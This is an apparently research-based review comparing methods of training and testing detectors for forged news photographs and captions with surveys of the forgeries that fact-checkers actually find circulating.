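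HAMMER seems to miss altered captions as well as replaced backgrounds. Of the 5,000 new pairs, 3,000 also have an altered caption, with either an added emotion or an unrelated subject, action and place. HAMMER trained on similar caption edits. If the test covered all 5,000 pairs, HAMMER flagged about 955. Even if all of those had altered captions, it would have found less than a third of the 3,000.

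*DGM4+* also tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP with no training on forgeries. The method compares the caption with the person and with the background separately, and flags the pair if the background matches better. It flagged 74% of the pairs. But many of the captions were written to mention the background, and without genuine pairs the test can't show how often the method would flag an ordinary news photograph.

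### General models without special training

A multimodal language model never trained on these datasets cannot have learned their shortcuts, unless its general training included similar data. But such models have so far scored poorly on synthetic news forgeries. On DGM4, Shen and colleagues measured 51.6% accuracy for the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B and between 48% and 51% for three others. On ROM, Wang and colleagues measured 43.3% for GPT-4o and 44.4% for Gemini 2.5, averaged over the five outlets. MMD-Agent, a 34-billion-parameter system that reasons in several steps and consults Wikipedia, reached 57.5%.

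Some of these scores mainly reflect a tendency to answer "genuine". Yeh and colleagues found that InternVL3.5-8B had an accuracy of 33.3% on DGM4 and an AUC of exactly 0.5. About a third of DGM4's pairs are genuine, so a model that called every pair genuine would score about the same. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B had an accuracy of 54.7% and an AUC of 0.64, so it could tell forged pairs from genuine ones, but only weakly.

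Scores may depend as much on the task researchers set as on the model. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 56.2% on MDSM in Shen and colleagues' test but averaged 33.3% across the same dataset's five outlets in Zhang and colleagues' test. Shen and colleagues' own detectors classify news as real or fake, whereas Zhang and colleagues' detector chooses among six descriptions of the image-caption pair and locates the altered face. If each team gave Qwen the same task as its own detector, the difference in tasks could explain much of the gap.

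Newer models have so far been tested differently. *Beyond Generation* (October 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and several Gemini models on wholly generated faces without captions. The quality of a generator's images was a much better predictor of how hard they were to detect than whether the same company had made both generator and detector. In AUDITS, by contrast, quality hardly mattered, perhaps because general models rely on the visible flaws that people notice, while specialised detectors use fainter traces. Showing GPT-5 a real picture for comparison raised its accuracy by 4.9 points, but doing the same seemed to hinder the Gemini models.

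The general models in the news-pair tests date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores probably understate what current models can do. Most of them also had only the picture and the caption to work from. A model with web search could look for the original photograph of Mayor Tesch on the quay, and finding it would be stronger evidence than any trace in the pixels.

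## Experiments that change how the training forgeries are made

The general training methods that Nichols and colleagues tried on AUDITS helped some detectors and harmed others. Another approach is to keep the network and change the forgeries it learns from. Most experiments of this kind use faces cropped from videos, without captions, because many teams have published test sets of such faces. The AUC figures for videos use the detector's average score over each video's frames.

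### Imitating only the blend

The four forging programs behind FaceForensics++ alter faces in different ways, but all of them blend the result into a real frame. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) imitates only this last step, and its training forgeries contain no generated faces:

1. For each real face, a program searches other videos for faces with similarly placed landmarks and picks one at random from the 100 closest.
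2. It draws a mask around the landmarks, distorts its shape at random and blurs its edge.
3. It matches the average colours of the two faces and blends them.

The detector, also called Face X-ray, learns to draw the edge of the blend. The correct brightness of each pixel in its drawing is

B = 4 × M × (1 − M)

where M is the value of the mask. Where M falls from 1 through 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 to 0, B is 0, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0. A forged face therefore gets a bright outline, and an unaltered picture stays black. A small classifier then turns the drawing into a verdict.

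The researchers also tested the training data without this drawing step. They trained Xception, an ordinary image classifier, on the output of one forging program at a time. Its AUC across all four programs was between 0.75 and 0.83, depending on which program it was trained on. The same network reached 0.96 when trained only on the blends.

The comparison on other datasets involved different detectors as well as different training forgeries. Xception trained on FaceForensics++ scored 0.88 on Google's DFD videos, 0.49 on an early release of the Deepfake Detection Challenge and 0.36 on Celeb-DF, a set of celebrity videos. Face X-ray trained on blends scored 0.93, 0.71 and 0.75 on the same datasets. Adding the FaceForensics++ forgeries to its training data raised these scores to 0.95, 0.81 and 0.81, so the output of real forging programs contained something useful that the blends lacked.

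### Blending a face with itself

Two strangers' faces sometimes fit together so badly that the blend is too easy to spot. Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, therefore blend each face with an altered copy of itself. Their program makes two copies of a picture and slightly changes the colour, brightness or sharpness of one. It resizes and shifts the copy that will supply the face, then blends it into the other at a strength between 25% and 100%. A self-blended picture of Mayor Tesch would still show Tesch with the same expression, so a detector could recognise it only by the edge of the blend and the small mismatches across it.

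Shiohara and Yamasaki also recreated the older method and trained the same network on both kinds of blend, using genuine videos from FaceForensics++. The table gives the AUC on five other datasets. DFDC is the Deepfake Detection Challenge, and FFIW contains YouTube videos, often with several people in them.

| Test set | Two people blended | Face blended with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 0.694 | 0.932 |
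| DFDC, early release | 0.687 | 0.862 |
| DFDC | 0.666 | 0.724 |
| DFD | 0.975 | 0.976 |
| FFIW | 0.857 | 0.848 |

Self-blending greatly improved the score on the first two sets, but it made almost no difference on DFD and slightly lowered the score on FFIW. Choosing better-matched strangers did not help the older method, whose average over the five sets stayed at 0.776 when the program picked from the 20 closest faces instead of 100.

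Later tests of the original self-blending detector only partly reproduced its scores. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) measured 0.86 on Celeb-DF and 0.88 on DFD, both well below the original figures. The detector scored 0.88 on FFIW, but only 0.60 on two newer datasets, Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak 2.0. A variant called *FSBI* (2024), which extracts frequency features from the self-blended pictures, did slightly worse than the original across 15 datasets, at 0.79 against 0.81.

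Yermakov and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with a newer network, pairing genuine videos from each of five datasets with either that dataset's own forgeries or the same number of self-blended images. The table shows the average AUC on datasets other than the one used for training.

| Training dataset | Its own forgeries | Self-blended images |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.888 | 0.876 |
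| FFIW | 0.815 | 0.917 |
| DeepSpeak 1.1 | 0.820 | 0.907 |
| DeepSpeak 2.0 | 0.676 | 0.900 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 0.745 | 0.896 |

The gain is large on four datasets but absent on FaceForensics++, which most teams train on. Yermakov and colleagues suggest that the forgeries in FaceForensics++ have such strong blending marks that a detector learns the same thing from either source. To test this, they added self-blended images to the ordinary FaceForensics++ training set. Labelling these images fake raised the average AUC from 0.893 to 0.911, and labelling them genuine lowered it to 0.828, so the network had evidently relied heavily on blending marks.

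This reliance can cause false alarms. Yermakov and colleagues brightened real faces by 10% and pasted them back with a sharp edge, and a leading detector called GenD separated them from untouched faces with an AUC above 0.96. With a blurred edge, GenD needed a change of about 60% to reach the same score. A picture editor who lightens a face in shadow could therefore set off such a detector without changing what the photograph shows.

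### When nothing is pasted

Shiohara and Yamasaki's detector had an AUC of only 0.69 on pictures of faces that StyleGAN had generated entirely. The original Face X-ray study had predicted this weakness, because such pictures have no blended edge.

A detector trained on self-blended images can still catch a face generated by a diffusion model if the face is pasted back into the frame. Yermakov and colleagues trained such a detector, BlenD, and tested it on the individual forging programs in DeepSpeak 2.0. It scored 0.98 on Diff2Lip, which generates a face with diffusion and pastes it back, and 0.55, 0.62 and 0.66 on three programs that paste nothing back. BlenD would therefore probably do better on a diffusion face swap pasted into the photograph of the quay than on the same swap made by an instruction-following editor that redraws the whole picture.

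*TwinD*, a second study by the same team (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026), separated ten datasets of pasted faces from five in which a generator made the entire frame. The original self-blending detector averaged 0.86 on the pasted faces and 0.62 on the generated frames. None of the nine earlier face detectors in the test averaged more than 0.78 on the generated frames.

### Giving real and fake pictures the same history

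Detectors for wholly generated pictures have to find a different trace, the one left by the generator. If the real and fake training pictures differ in format, size or subject, a detector can easily learn those differences instead. One remedy is to match the real and fake pictures in these respects, so that ideally only the generator's trace separates them.

In the simplest experiment, Grommelt and colleagues retrained detectors on GenImage pictures that all had the same JPEG quality, then tested the detectors across generators at three levels of compression. Accuracy rose from 53.9% to 67.2% on lightly compressed pictures, from 50.6% to 59.4% at medium compression and from 50.6% to 55.1% at the strongest. Most of the gain disappeared at the strongest level, which a picture may undergo on social media.

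Sundara Rajan and colleagues also matched content and size, by using an autoencoder copy of each genuine photograph as its fake. They kept the network and training recipe of an older detector by Corvi and colleagues, which had been trained on pictures generated from text. The new detector caught 95% of pictures from Playground, a generator with a similar autoencoder but a much larger diffusion network, compared with 82% for the older one. Training on each photograph and its copy together, with identical crops, raised the share to 99%. After random compression, blurring, resizing and colour changes, the older detector caught 24%, the new one 61% and the version trained on pairs 76%.

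Training on the matched pairs also required fewer examples. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real pictures, a detector trained on 10,000 photographs and their copies caught 98% of the fakes. The older method caught 96% even with 100,000 pictures of each kind.

The copies still left the detector a shortcut. Some of the genuine photographs were WebP files, a compressed format common on websites, and the copies lacked the marks this compression leaves. The detector learned to treat those marks as a sign of a real picture, so its fake scores fell sharply when the researchers saved generated pictures as WebP. To control the training files completely, they trained another detector on abstract patterns drawn by short computer programs and on autoencoder copies of those patterns. This detector was much less sensitive to WebP. It still caught more than 98% of unprocessed pictures from each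 of six groups of generators, but it recognised only 85% of real pictures as genuine.

The detectors missed most pictures from FLUX.1, whose autoencoder stores 16 numbers per cell instead of four. The older detector caught 3% of them, and the two matched versions caught 10% and 26%. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the method and also found that it worked on generators that shared the autoencoder used for the copies but did poorly on others.

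Detectors may miss FLUX pictures partly because of where the threshold is set. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* kept one network and changed only the fake pictures it learned from. When those fakes were autoencoder copies made by Stable Diffusion 2.1, the detector's AUC on FLUX was 0.98, which means it nearly always scored a FLUX picture higher than a real one. But its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real pictures and the share of fakes it gets right, was only 64%. If it recognised nearly all real pictures, it caught only about 28% of those from FLUX, close to Sundara Rajan and colleagues' best result. The detector seems to have picked up the trace in FLUX pictures, but too weakly for most of their scores to reach the threshold.

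The same study tested several other ways to make the fakes. The table shows average scores over seven generators and three social media collections, and the scores on the Reddit collection alone.

| Fake training pictures | Average AUC | Average balanced accuracy | AUC on Reddit | Balanced accuracy on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from a text description of each photograph | 0.935 | 61.9% | 0.844 | 67.2% |
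| Autoencoder copies | 0.946 | 80.7% | 0.778 | 75.5% |
| Copies with added diffusion steps | 0.947 | 81.4% | 0.757 | 66.3% |
| The same, plus locally inpainted versions | 0.980 | 92.2% | 0.894 | 81.2% |
| The same, with the most extensive inpainting | 0.993 | 96.4% | 0.958 | 86.3% |

Simple copies raised average accuracy by 19 percentage points but barely changed the average AUC, so most of their benefit came from scores that suited the threshold better. On Reddit pictures, the copies lowered the AUC. Inpainted examples, which keep the original pixels around the redrawn object, improved both measures. The researchers found the fakes in the social media collections through tags, so some were presumably labelled as AI pictures and not meant to deceive.

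Chen and colleagues instead replace the highest frequencies in each autoencoder copy with those of the original photograph, then average the two pictures with a random weight. This removes the excess fine detail they had found in their copies. They report gains over earlier detectors of 12 percentage points on GenImage, 7 on pictures from the web and 18 on a new set called EvalGEN. EvalGEN contains no real pictures, so a detector could improve there just by labelling more pictures as fake. The earlier detectors also used different networks, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the training pictures.

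*TwinD*, by Yermakov and colleagues, retested the released detectors from these three studies on 19 face datasets, and much of their advantage disappeared. The average AUC was 0.66 for Sundara Rajan and colleagues' detector, 0.69 for Chen and colleagues' and 0.74 for the one trained with inpainting, which scored 0.985 on one dataset and 0.486, about chance, on another.

### More tools or more examples

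In the *TwinD* study, Yermakov and colleagues combined matched copies with blending. They passed real frames through the autoencoder of a video generator, then restored the original pixels in random areas, so the detector had to find the autoencoder's trace even when it covered only part of the frame. They also blended frames with altered copies of themselves, using a round mask instead of a face-shaped one, and added the usual FaceForensics++ forgeries to the training data.

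Every version in the table trained on the same number of pairs in each pass through the data, so the comparison tests whether adding another kind of forgery helps more than using more examples of the same kind.

| Training forgeries | Pasted faces | Generated frames | All 19 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ forgeries | 0.966 | 0.709 | 0.857 |
| Blended copies | 0.972 | 0.734 | 0.868 |
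| Autoencoder copies | 0.649 | 0.914 | 0.757 |
| Both kinds of copy | 0.961 | 0.946 | 0.943 |
| All three | 0.979 | 0.953 | 0.961 |

Combining the two kinds of copy worked much better than using either alone, because each left a trace that the other lacked. Training on both transferred better than training on the FaceForensics++ forgeries, even though neither kind of copy changes anyone's identity or expression. Part of that advantage came from additional genuine faces. When the genuine videos came only from FaceForensics++, the combined copies scored 0.913 instead of 0.943, still higher than the 0.857 for the FaceForensics++ forgeries.

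More varied training forgeries did not always help. Shiohara and Yamasaki mixed self-blended images with blends of two people, and a detector trained on the mixture did worse on four of five datasets than one trained on self-blended images alone. Both methods imitate the same step in making a forgery, so the older two-person blends may have added easier examples without adding a new trace to detect.

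The number of forging tools is also a poor guide to transfer. In the comparison described earlier, training on FaceForensics++, which has four generators, gave an average AUC of 0.888, against 0.745 for Celeb-DF++, whose test portion covers 22. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this to show that more tools do harm. According to Yermakov and colleagues, earlier research with ScaleDF, a collection of 8.8 million fakes made by 102 methods, found that transfer improves predictably with the amount and diversity of fake training data.

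The researchers trained BlenD on 25,000 of ScaleDF's genuine faces and a self-blended version of each, without using any of ScaleDF's fakes. Its average AUC over 15 datasets was 0.913, compared with 0.904 for GenD, which was trained on FaceForensics++. In smaller trials, most of the benefit of adding data came from the first 5,000 or so training pictures. But the comparison did not include a detector trained on all 102 forgery methods, so it does not refute the argument for using more forging tools. BlenD still depended indirectly on real forging programs, because the researchers used 4,474 deepfake videos to choose its final version.

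The best autoencoder for making training copies depends on the test. Yermakov and colleagues trained a detector on copies from each of five autoencoders and tested each detector on 17 generators. The best detector averaged 0.956, and the others averaged between 0.894 and 0.923. One of the others beat it in most tests on one dataset but trailed it by as much as 0.275 on another. The researchers have not yet tried using several autoencoders together.

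*TwinD* also leaves out some of the hardest cases for news photographs. The researchers removed videos with faces less than 100 pixels across, so the 60-pixel face in the crowd photograph would have been too small. Shrinking the pictures hurt the new detector's performance more than its rivals', although the new detector still outperformed them at both reduced sizes tested. The detector receives only a face and a narrow margin around it, so the results provide little evidence about replaced backgrounds.

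None of these experiments adds circulating forgeries to the training set. The closest comparison, in the Face X-ray study, includes a detector trained on forgeries from one program and four pictures from a second. It was 73% accurate on the second program, while two detectors trained without the four pictures reached 63% and 54%. Face X-ray was also trained without them and reached 86%. These were four different detectors, so it is unclear how much the extra pictures helped.

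### Training on invented captions, testing on real ones

Experiments with captions have tested detectors on material closer to the misinformation that circulates. *Synthetic Misinformers* (2023) compared several ways to make false image-caption pairs for training and tested the resulting detectors on real cases. When a program had made the false captions by swapping names, detectors that used only the text could outperform those that also used the picture, as with TamperedNews. *VERITE* (2023) introduced a test set designed to account for such clues, which lie in the text or the picture alone. It contains 338 true pairs, 338 pictures with false captions and 324 pictures out of context, all from real cases.

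In *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) tested false captions written by the multimodal model LLaVA as training data for detectors. They gave LLaVA 35,536 genuine pairs of news images and captions and asked it to write a false caption for each image. For a photograph of an evacuation after heavy flooding, it described people "enjoying a leisurely swim in the flooded streets".

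The researchers selected these examples in two stages. First, they tested whether LLaVA could detect fake captions written under different instructions. They dropped an instruction if LLaVA detected more than 80% of its captions, or if the captions merely described the picture or repeated the true caption. For the four instructions they kept, LLaVA detected between 57% and 75% of the captions. Second, they removed captions that were much longer than the originals, because LLaVA often padded a true statement instead of changing it.

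The second stage helped on real cases even though it made the training set smaller. Two detectors did best on VERITE when a false caption could be at most 10 characters longer than the original, a limit that left 28% of the pairs, or about 10,000. On synthetic test captions, accuracy was highest with no limit. Across all the versions tested, higher accuracy on synthetic captions was associated with slightly lower accuracy on VERITE.

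The next table compares four detectors on VERITE's true and false captions, where guessing would give 50%. NESt consists of captions with swapped names, and CHASMA pairs pictures with mismatched captions. LAMAR, Papadopoulos and colleagues' detector, estimates the embedding of the true caption from the picture and the given caption, then uses that estimate as additional evidence.

| Detector | CHASMA | NESt | LLaVA captions |
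|---|---|---|---|
| LAMAR | 59.8% | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| RED-DOT | 58.0% | 57.0% | 63.3% |
| AITR | 58.3% | 58.4% | 62.9% |
| DT-Transformer | 57.8% | 58.7% | 61.8% |

All four did best with the LLaVA captions, although NESt has nearly 850,000 false captions. Papadopoulos and colleagues report relative improvements of 7.8% and 10.4% for LAMAR, which are 4.8 and 6.2 percentage points. The smaller gain amounts to about 32 of the 676 test pairs. The true gain may be smaller still, because the researchers used VERITE scores to choose which of the four sets of LLaVA captions to keep.

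The advantage of LLaVA captions over CHASMA nearly disappeared when the detectors also had to recognise out-of-context pictures, for which the researchers added pairs from NewsCLIPpings to the training set. With LLaVA captions instead of CHASMA, LAMAR's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.2%, RED-DOT's and AITR's each rose by 0.3 percentage points, and DT-Transformer's fell by 2.2 points.

When LAMAR was trained on LLaVA captions, its recall for false captions rose from 18% to 59%, but the share of true pairs it recognised fell from 90% to 59%. On a picture desk, where most captions are true, this version would raise about four times as many false alarms.

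## Surveys of the altered pictures that circulate

Experiments that test a detector on one kind of forgery don't measure how often people outside research make that kind. The best evidence of that comes from fact-checkers, who publish an article on each false picture they expose. For the AMMeBa survey, Dufour and colleagues, from Google and several fact-checking organisations, had people read and label 135,838 English-language fact-checks from 166 websites.

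### How AMMeBa sorted its pictures

The team collected fact-checks that carry ClaimReview, a set of tags that lets software read the claim and the verdict. Most date from after 2016, when the tags came into use. Eighty-three trained raters in India and the United States did the labelling, which ended in November 2023. They had to accept each fact-check's account rather than judge the pictures for themselves.

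The raters first decided whether a claim depended on a picture, a video or a sound recording, meaning that it would become incoherent or much weaker without it. About 80% of recent claims did. Pictures were once the most common medium, but by the end more than 60% of these claims involved video. For claims with pictures, the raters followed the fact-check's link to the original post and labelled each picture there. This produced about 46,600 combinations of claim and picture, sorted into three kinds that can overlap:

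- In a context manipulation, the claim gives a false account of a picture that is often genuine, as in an out-of-context pair.
- In a text-based image, the false claim is written out in the picture, and anything else in it is irrelevant.
- In a content manipulation, someone has altered or generated pixels so that the result seems to belong to the scene.

Dufour and colleagues plot most of their shares as curves and give few exact percentages, but the order is clear. Context manipulations were the most common throughout, followed by text-based images and then content manipulations. Among the content manipulations, AI pictures were a tiny fraction until early 2023. Most of the others were either ordinary edits, such as a shark added to a flooded subway, or changes to words on an object, such as the airline's name on a plane. By November 2023, AI pictures were nearly as common as either group.

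AMMeBa has no category for face swaps or replaced backgrounds. Its AI category includes pictures generated "in whole or in part", so a genuine photograph with an AI-swapped face counts the same as a wholly generated scene. A face swap made with ordinary editing software goes into the same group as the shark.

The circulating pictures in the survey look different from those in the training sets. Collages, screenshots and pictures with added text or graphics outnumbered plain photographs, and about 80% of all pictures contained some text. In most context manipulations, the picture itself contained the text that gave the false context. A detector such as HAMMER, which takes a clean photograph and a separate caption as input, would first need software to cut out the photograph and read the text. Taking a screenshot can also weaken the traces of an edit.

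### Counts from 2025 and 2026

AMMeBa ended just as AI pictures became common. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network whose members include the news agencies AFP and dpa, now counts each month how many of its members' fact-checks concern content created or manipulated with AI. EDMO (2026) described the share for December 2025 as a record. EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) gives the figures for June, Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026) those for July, and EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) those for September.

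| Month | Fact-checks | Involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| July 2026 | 1,397 | 253 | 18% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The share was about four percentage points lower in May than in June and fell in August, so these figures show no steady rise during 2026. They combine pictures with video, and edited material with wholly generated material.

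The increase is clearer at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Its *Annual Review 2025* reports that staff suspected AI in four fact-checks published in November 2024 and in at least 27 published in October 2025. By October 2026, Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) put AI-generated content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa looked at 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages and found that 81.2% of the cases involving AI dated from January 2024 or later, after AMMeBa had ended (Agência Brasil, 2026).

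ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) is more useful here because it has a category for face swaps. It covers 3,876 claims that 49 fact-checking organisations examined between January and the start of June 2026. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the claims by type and, separately, by AI technique, so the last two rows of the table overlap with those above.

| Category | Claims | Share of all claims |
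|---|---|---|
| Old or out-of-context pictures and videos | 1,124 | 29% |
| AI-generated pictures | 422 | 11% |
| Manipulated pictures | 206 | 5% |
| AI editing or inpainting | 132 | 3% |
| AI face swaps, in pictures and videos | 107 | 3% |

Old and out-of-context material is still by far the most common kind, as it was in AMMeBa. But generated pictures now outnumber manipulated ones two to one, so a detector that can only find edits in genuine photographs would miss many false pictures.

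The number of face swaps in still pictures is between 0 and 107. It is probably well below 107, because the report also lists 136 deepfake videos, where face swaps are most likely to appear. The report has no category for replaced backgrounds, but some may be among the 132 cases of AI editing or the 46 cases it calls composites or collages.

Even the shares of the broader categories vary within the collection. An earlier edition from ImageWhisperer covered the first 2,189 claims, and 6.9% of those were manipulated pictures. Among the roughly 1,700 claims added later, the share was about 3.3%. The difference may reflect a change in the mix of forgeries, in the search terms that found them, or in the way Gemini sorted them.

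### Photographs that forgers altered

Individual cases show more about how people edit news photographs. After protests in France on 17 October 2026, a video circulated of a blonde woman arguing with a crowd in front of a broken shop window. Two days later, a post on X showed a still from the video beside a photograph in which the same woman seemed to hold an English placard reading "Refugees welcome here".

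The photograph with the placard was a forgery. According to Lead Stories' *Image Of Woman With 'Refugees Welcome Here' Sign* (2026), the original came from the picture agency Alamy and showed a different woman in the same blue sweater, surrounded by the same signs, at a London demonstration in June 2016. The fact-checkers also found a watermark in the forgery with SynthID, a tool that looks for invisible watermarks that participating AI companies put into their pictures.

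The American fact-checking site does not name the program that made the forgery. The watermark suggests a commercial image editor, which would probably have redrawn the whole photograph and left no blended edge for a detector to find.

Other forgers keep the person and change how they look. In September 2026, a picture circulated that showed the American political aide Natalie Harp with very long teeth and exposed gums. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Shows Natalie Harp Smiling With Prominent Teeth And Gums* (2026) compared it with the genuine photograph and ran it through AI detection tools, and both checks indicated an AI edit. Another altered picture that month showed a microphone casting a moustache-shaped shadow on the upper lip of Alice Weidel, who leads the far-right party Alternative for Germany. Lead Stories' *ALTERED Image Shows Shadow Mustache On AfD Leader Alice Weidel* (2026) explains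 that the original photograph from 2016 has the microphone but no shadow on Weidel's face.

A forger can also leave the face alone. Full Fact lists a photograph of the British MP Nadia Whittome in which someone changed the words on a placard from "refugees welcome" to "rapists welcome". The edit covers little of the picture but reverses its meaning, and a detector trained to draw boxes around altered faces would have no altered face to mark.

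None of these four forgeries has a replaced background. That is weak evidence that replaced backgrounds are rare, because four cases are very few and none of the surveys counts them. Another picture linked to the French protests was wholly generated, and showed an elderly couple whom robbers had supposedly stripped to their underwear. Theodosiou (2026), in *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated*, reports that AI detection tools exposed it. Forgers can now generate a whole false scene, including the people, so they may have less reason to cut a person out of a genuine photograph.

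People can also mistake a real scene for an invented one because the picture was edited. In December 2026, people questioned a photograph of the US congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father because it contained an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) found that the watermark came from an edit that hid parts of the picture to protect the family's privacy. A detector that correctly found this edit would still mislead users who took the result to mean that the scene was invented.

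### What fact-checkers don't count

Fact-checkers choose what to examine, and their interests change. Dufour and colleagues calculated how many separate fact-checks each picture received. For AI pictures, the number rose sharply in early 2023, when a generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and then fell to about the same level as for ordinary edits. They removed duplicates before calculating each kind of picture's share, so the picture of the Pope was not counted repeatedly, but this cannot correct for editors who had started to look harder for AI pictures.

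Short-lived trends also affect the counts. EDMO attributes the rise in June 2026 mainly to AI-generated clips of fans at the football World Cup, which have little to do with altered news photographs. Staffing and funding presumably affect the counts too. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* notes that social media companies have moved away from fact-checking, and that Meta ended its programme in 2025.

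Counts based on fact-checks leave out forgeries that go unnoticed, which is a more serious problem for anyone who builds detectors. Suppose 100 crude and 100 skilful forgeries circulate, and fact-checkers expose 80 of the crude ones and 20 of the skilful ones. Skilful forgeries then make up 20% of the count but half of what circulates. A test set built from fact-checks would have the same bias, so a detector could do better on it than on the forgeries that nobody has noticed.

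The way fact-checkers expose forgeries adds another bias. In all three Lead Stories cases of altered photographs, they relied at least partly on finding the original, which is easiest when a picture agency has published it. If the only copy of the genuine photograph of Mayor Tesch on the quay were on a local photographer's hard drive, a fact-checker might recognise the forgery as AI work but be unable to tell whether it began as a photograph, and could then count it as a generated picture. Dufour and colleagues found that fewer fact-checks presented an unaltered original in 2023. They attribute this partly to generated pictures, which have no original.

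Dufour and colleagues' raters could record only what a fact-check mentioned. The team saw several pictures with obvious signs of AI generation that the fact-checkers had not described as AI-generated. Other pictures had disappeared because platforms delete false posts, and the team expects the most harmful ones to disappear first.

The counts also depend on language and geography. AMMeBa includes only English-language fact-checks, and ImageWhisperer prioritizes English results from a search service that cannot return a complete list. About 1,200 of ImageWhisperer's 3,876 claims were aimed at South Asia and only 189 at Europe, which probably reflects where fact-checkers publish in English as much as where people forge pictures.

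The number of items also does not show how often each one was viewed. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, covers 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation, including videos, audio and chatbot answers, that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Two or three items could account for nearly all of those views. A large audience also does not necessarily mean harm. The researchers judged that 46 of the 112 items could have substantive consequences and that the other 66 had little or no such potential. They chose the items as examples, so these shares do not apply to AI misinformation in general.

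### How the training sets compare

The mix of alterations in the surveys is very different from the mix in the training sets. Most of the altered pairs in DGM4 contain an edited face. ROM is closer to what fact-checkers now find because it includes generated pictures. Neither dataset includes collages, screenshots or edited placards.

A training set does not need to contain forgeries in the same proportions as they circulate in public. A detector needs plenty of examples even of a rare forgery, and builders can later adjust its threshold to account for that rarity. It is harder to make up for a kind of forgery that is missing from the training set. DGM4's lack of edited text and of pictures with text laid over them is therefore a bigger weakness than its large number of face swaps.

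Shen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues claim that aligned forgeries are the realistic ones. No survey records whether picture and caption agree, but the London photograph partly supports the claim. Whoever altered it made the woman match the one in the French video, so the two halves of the post seemed to show the same person. The forgery still had a contradiction, because the placard was in English and named a British organisation. Noticing such a contradiction takes some knowledge of the world, and it can evidently go unnoticed for a while.

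But the forger started with a particular woman who was already in the news and changed a photograph to fit a story about her, whereas the faces in SAMM and MDSM were picked at random. A library of celebrities would probably not have included her, so a detector like RamDG could not have looked her up. The post also made its point by placing two pictures side by side, so there was no altered name in a caption to mark. Harp, Weidel and Whittome kept their own identities, so these forgeries needed no new name either. There is therefore good reason for aligned training forgeries to avoid obvious mismatches, but the cases give little support to the particular way they are made.

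There is less support for absurd backgrounds such as the classroom on Mars in *DGM4+*. According to ImageWhisperer, fact-checkers relied mainly on the impossibility of the scene in 66 of 3,876 cases, or 1.7%. Most of the AI pictures that EDMO describes for September 2026 show things that could have happened, such as a large crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb Airport, or the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni wearing a Palestinian flag at the United Nations. Absurd pictures may be more common than these figures suggest, because fact-checkers have little reason to examine a picture that nobody believes, but newsrooms also have little need for a detector to catch such pictures.

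## Tests on forgeries made by others

Circulating forgeries differ from training sets in many ways, but a detector might still work on them. To find out, researchers have collected suspicious pictures from social media and fact-checks, worked out which are fake, and run existing detectors on them. Most of these tests leave out captions. VERITE, described earlier, has real-world captions but mainly tests false captions and out-of-context pictures.

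### Deepfake-Eval-2024

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that people had found suspicious in 2024. Journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public had submitted it to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site that checked media for AI manipulation. The team added posts that X users had flagged, then removed duplicates and pictures without a realistic human face. This left 1,975 pictures, 1,208 of them fake, along with 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio.

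Seven people labelled the collection by looking for originals, fact-checks and visible signs of AI, such as merged fingers or misspelled words. A picture counted as fake if AI had generated or altered any part of it. The team left out any picture it could not classify, including most ordinary Photoshop edits, such as a changed placard, and face swaps made before 2023.

They then tested three public picture detectors and compared the results with those on the detectors' original test sets.

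| Detector | AUC, original tests | AUC, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Fakes flagged | Genuine pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 99.9% | 99% |
| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 87% | 83% |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 29% | 22% |

A better threshold would not have made these detectors reliable, because their AUC was close to chance. UFD was 63% accurate only because it labelled nearly every picture as fake and most of the pictures were fake.

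The original tests used wholly generated pictures, whereas the new collection also contains face swaps and partial edits, so both the kind of forgery and the source of the pictures changed. Chandra and colleagues do not score face swaps in still pictures separately.

Eight commercial detectors of fake pictures also took part, on condition that the team did not name them. The most accurate classified 86% of the pictures correctly and had an AUC of 0.88. It caught 79% of the fakes, and 97% of the pictures it flagged were fake. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine pictures. Another detector had a slightly higher AUC of 0.90 but was only 82% accurate.

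The researchers estimate that human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, but they did not test any. They base the figure on a check in which the team leader relabelled 269 of the pictures and disagreed with the first label in 9% of cases. Each time, one of the two had answered "unknown". Two people can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not show that the labels were accurate. The analysts could also search the web for the original, while the detectors had only the file.

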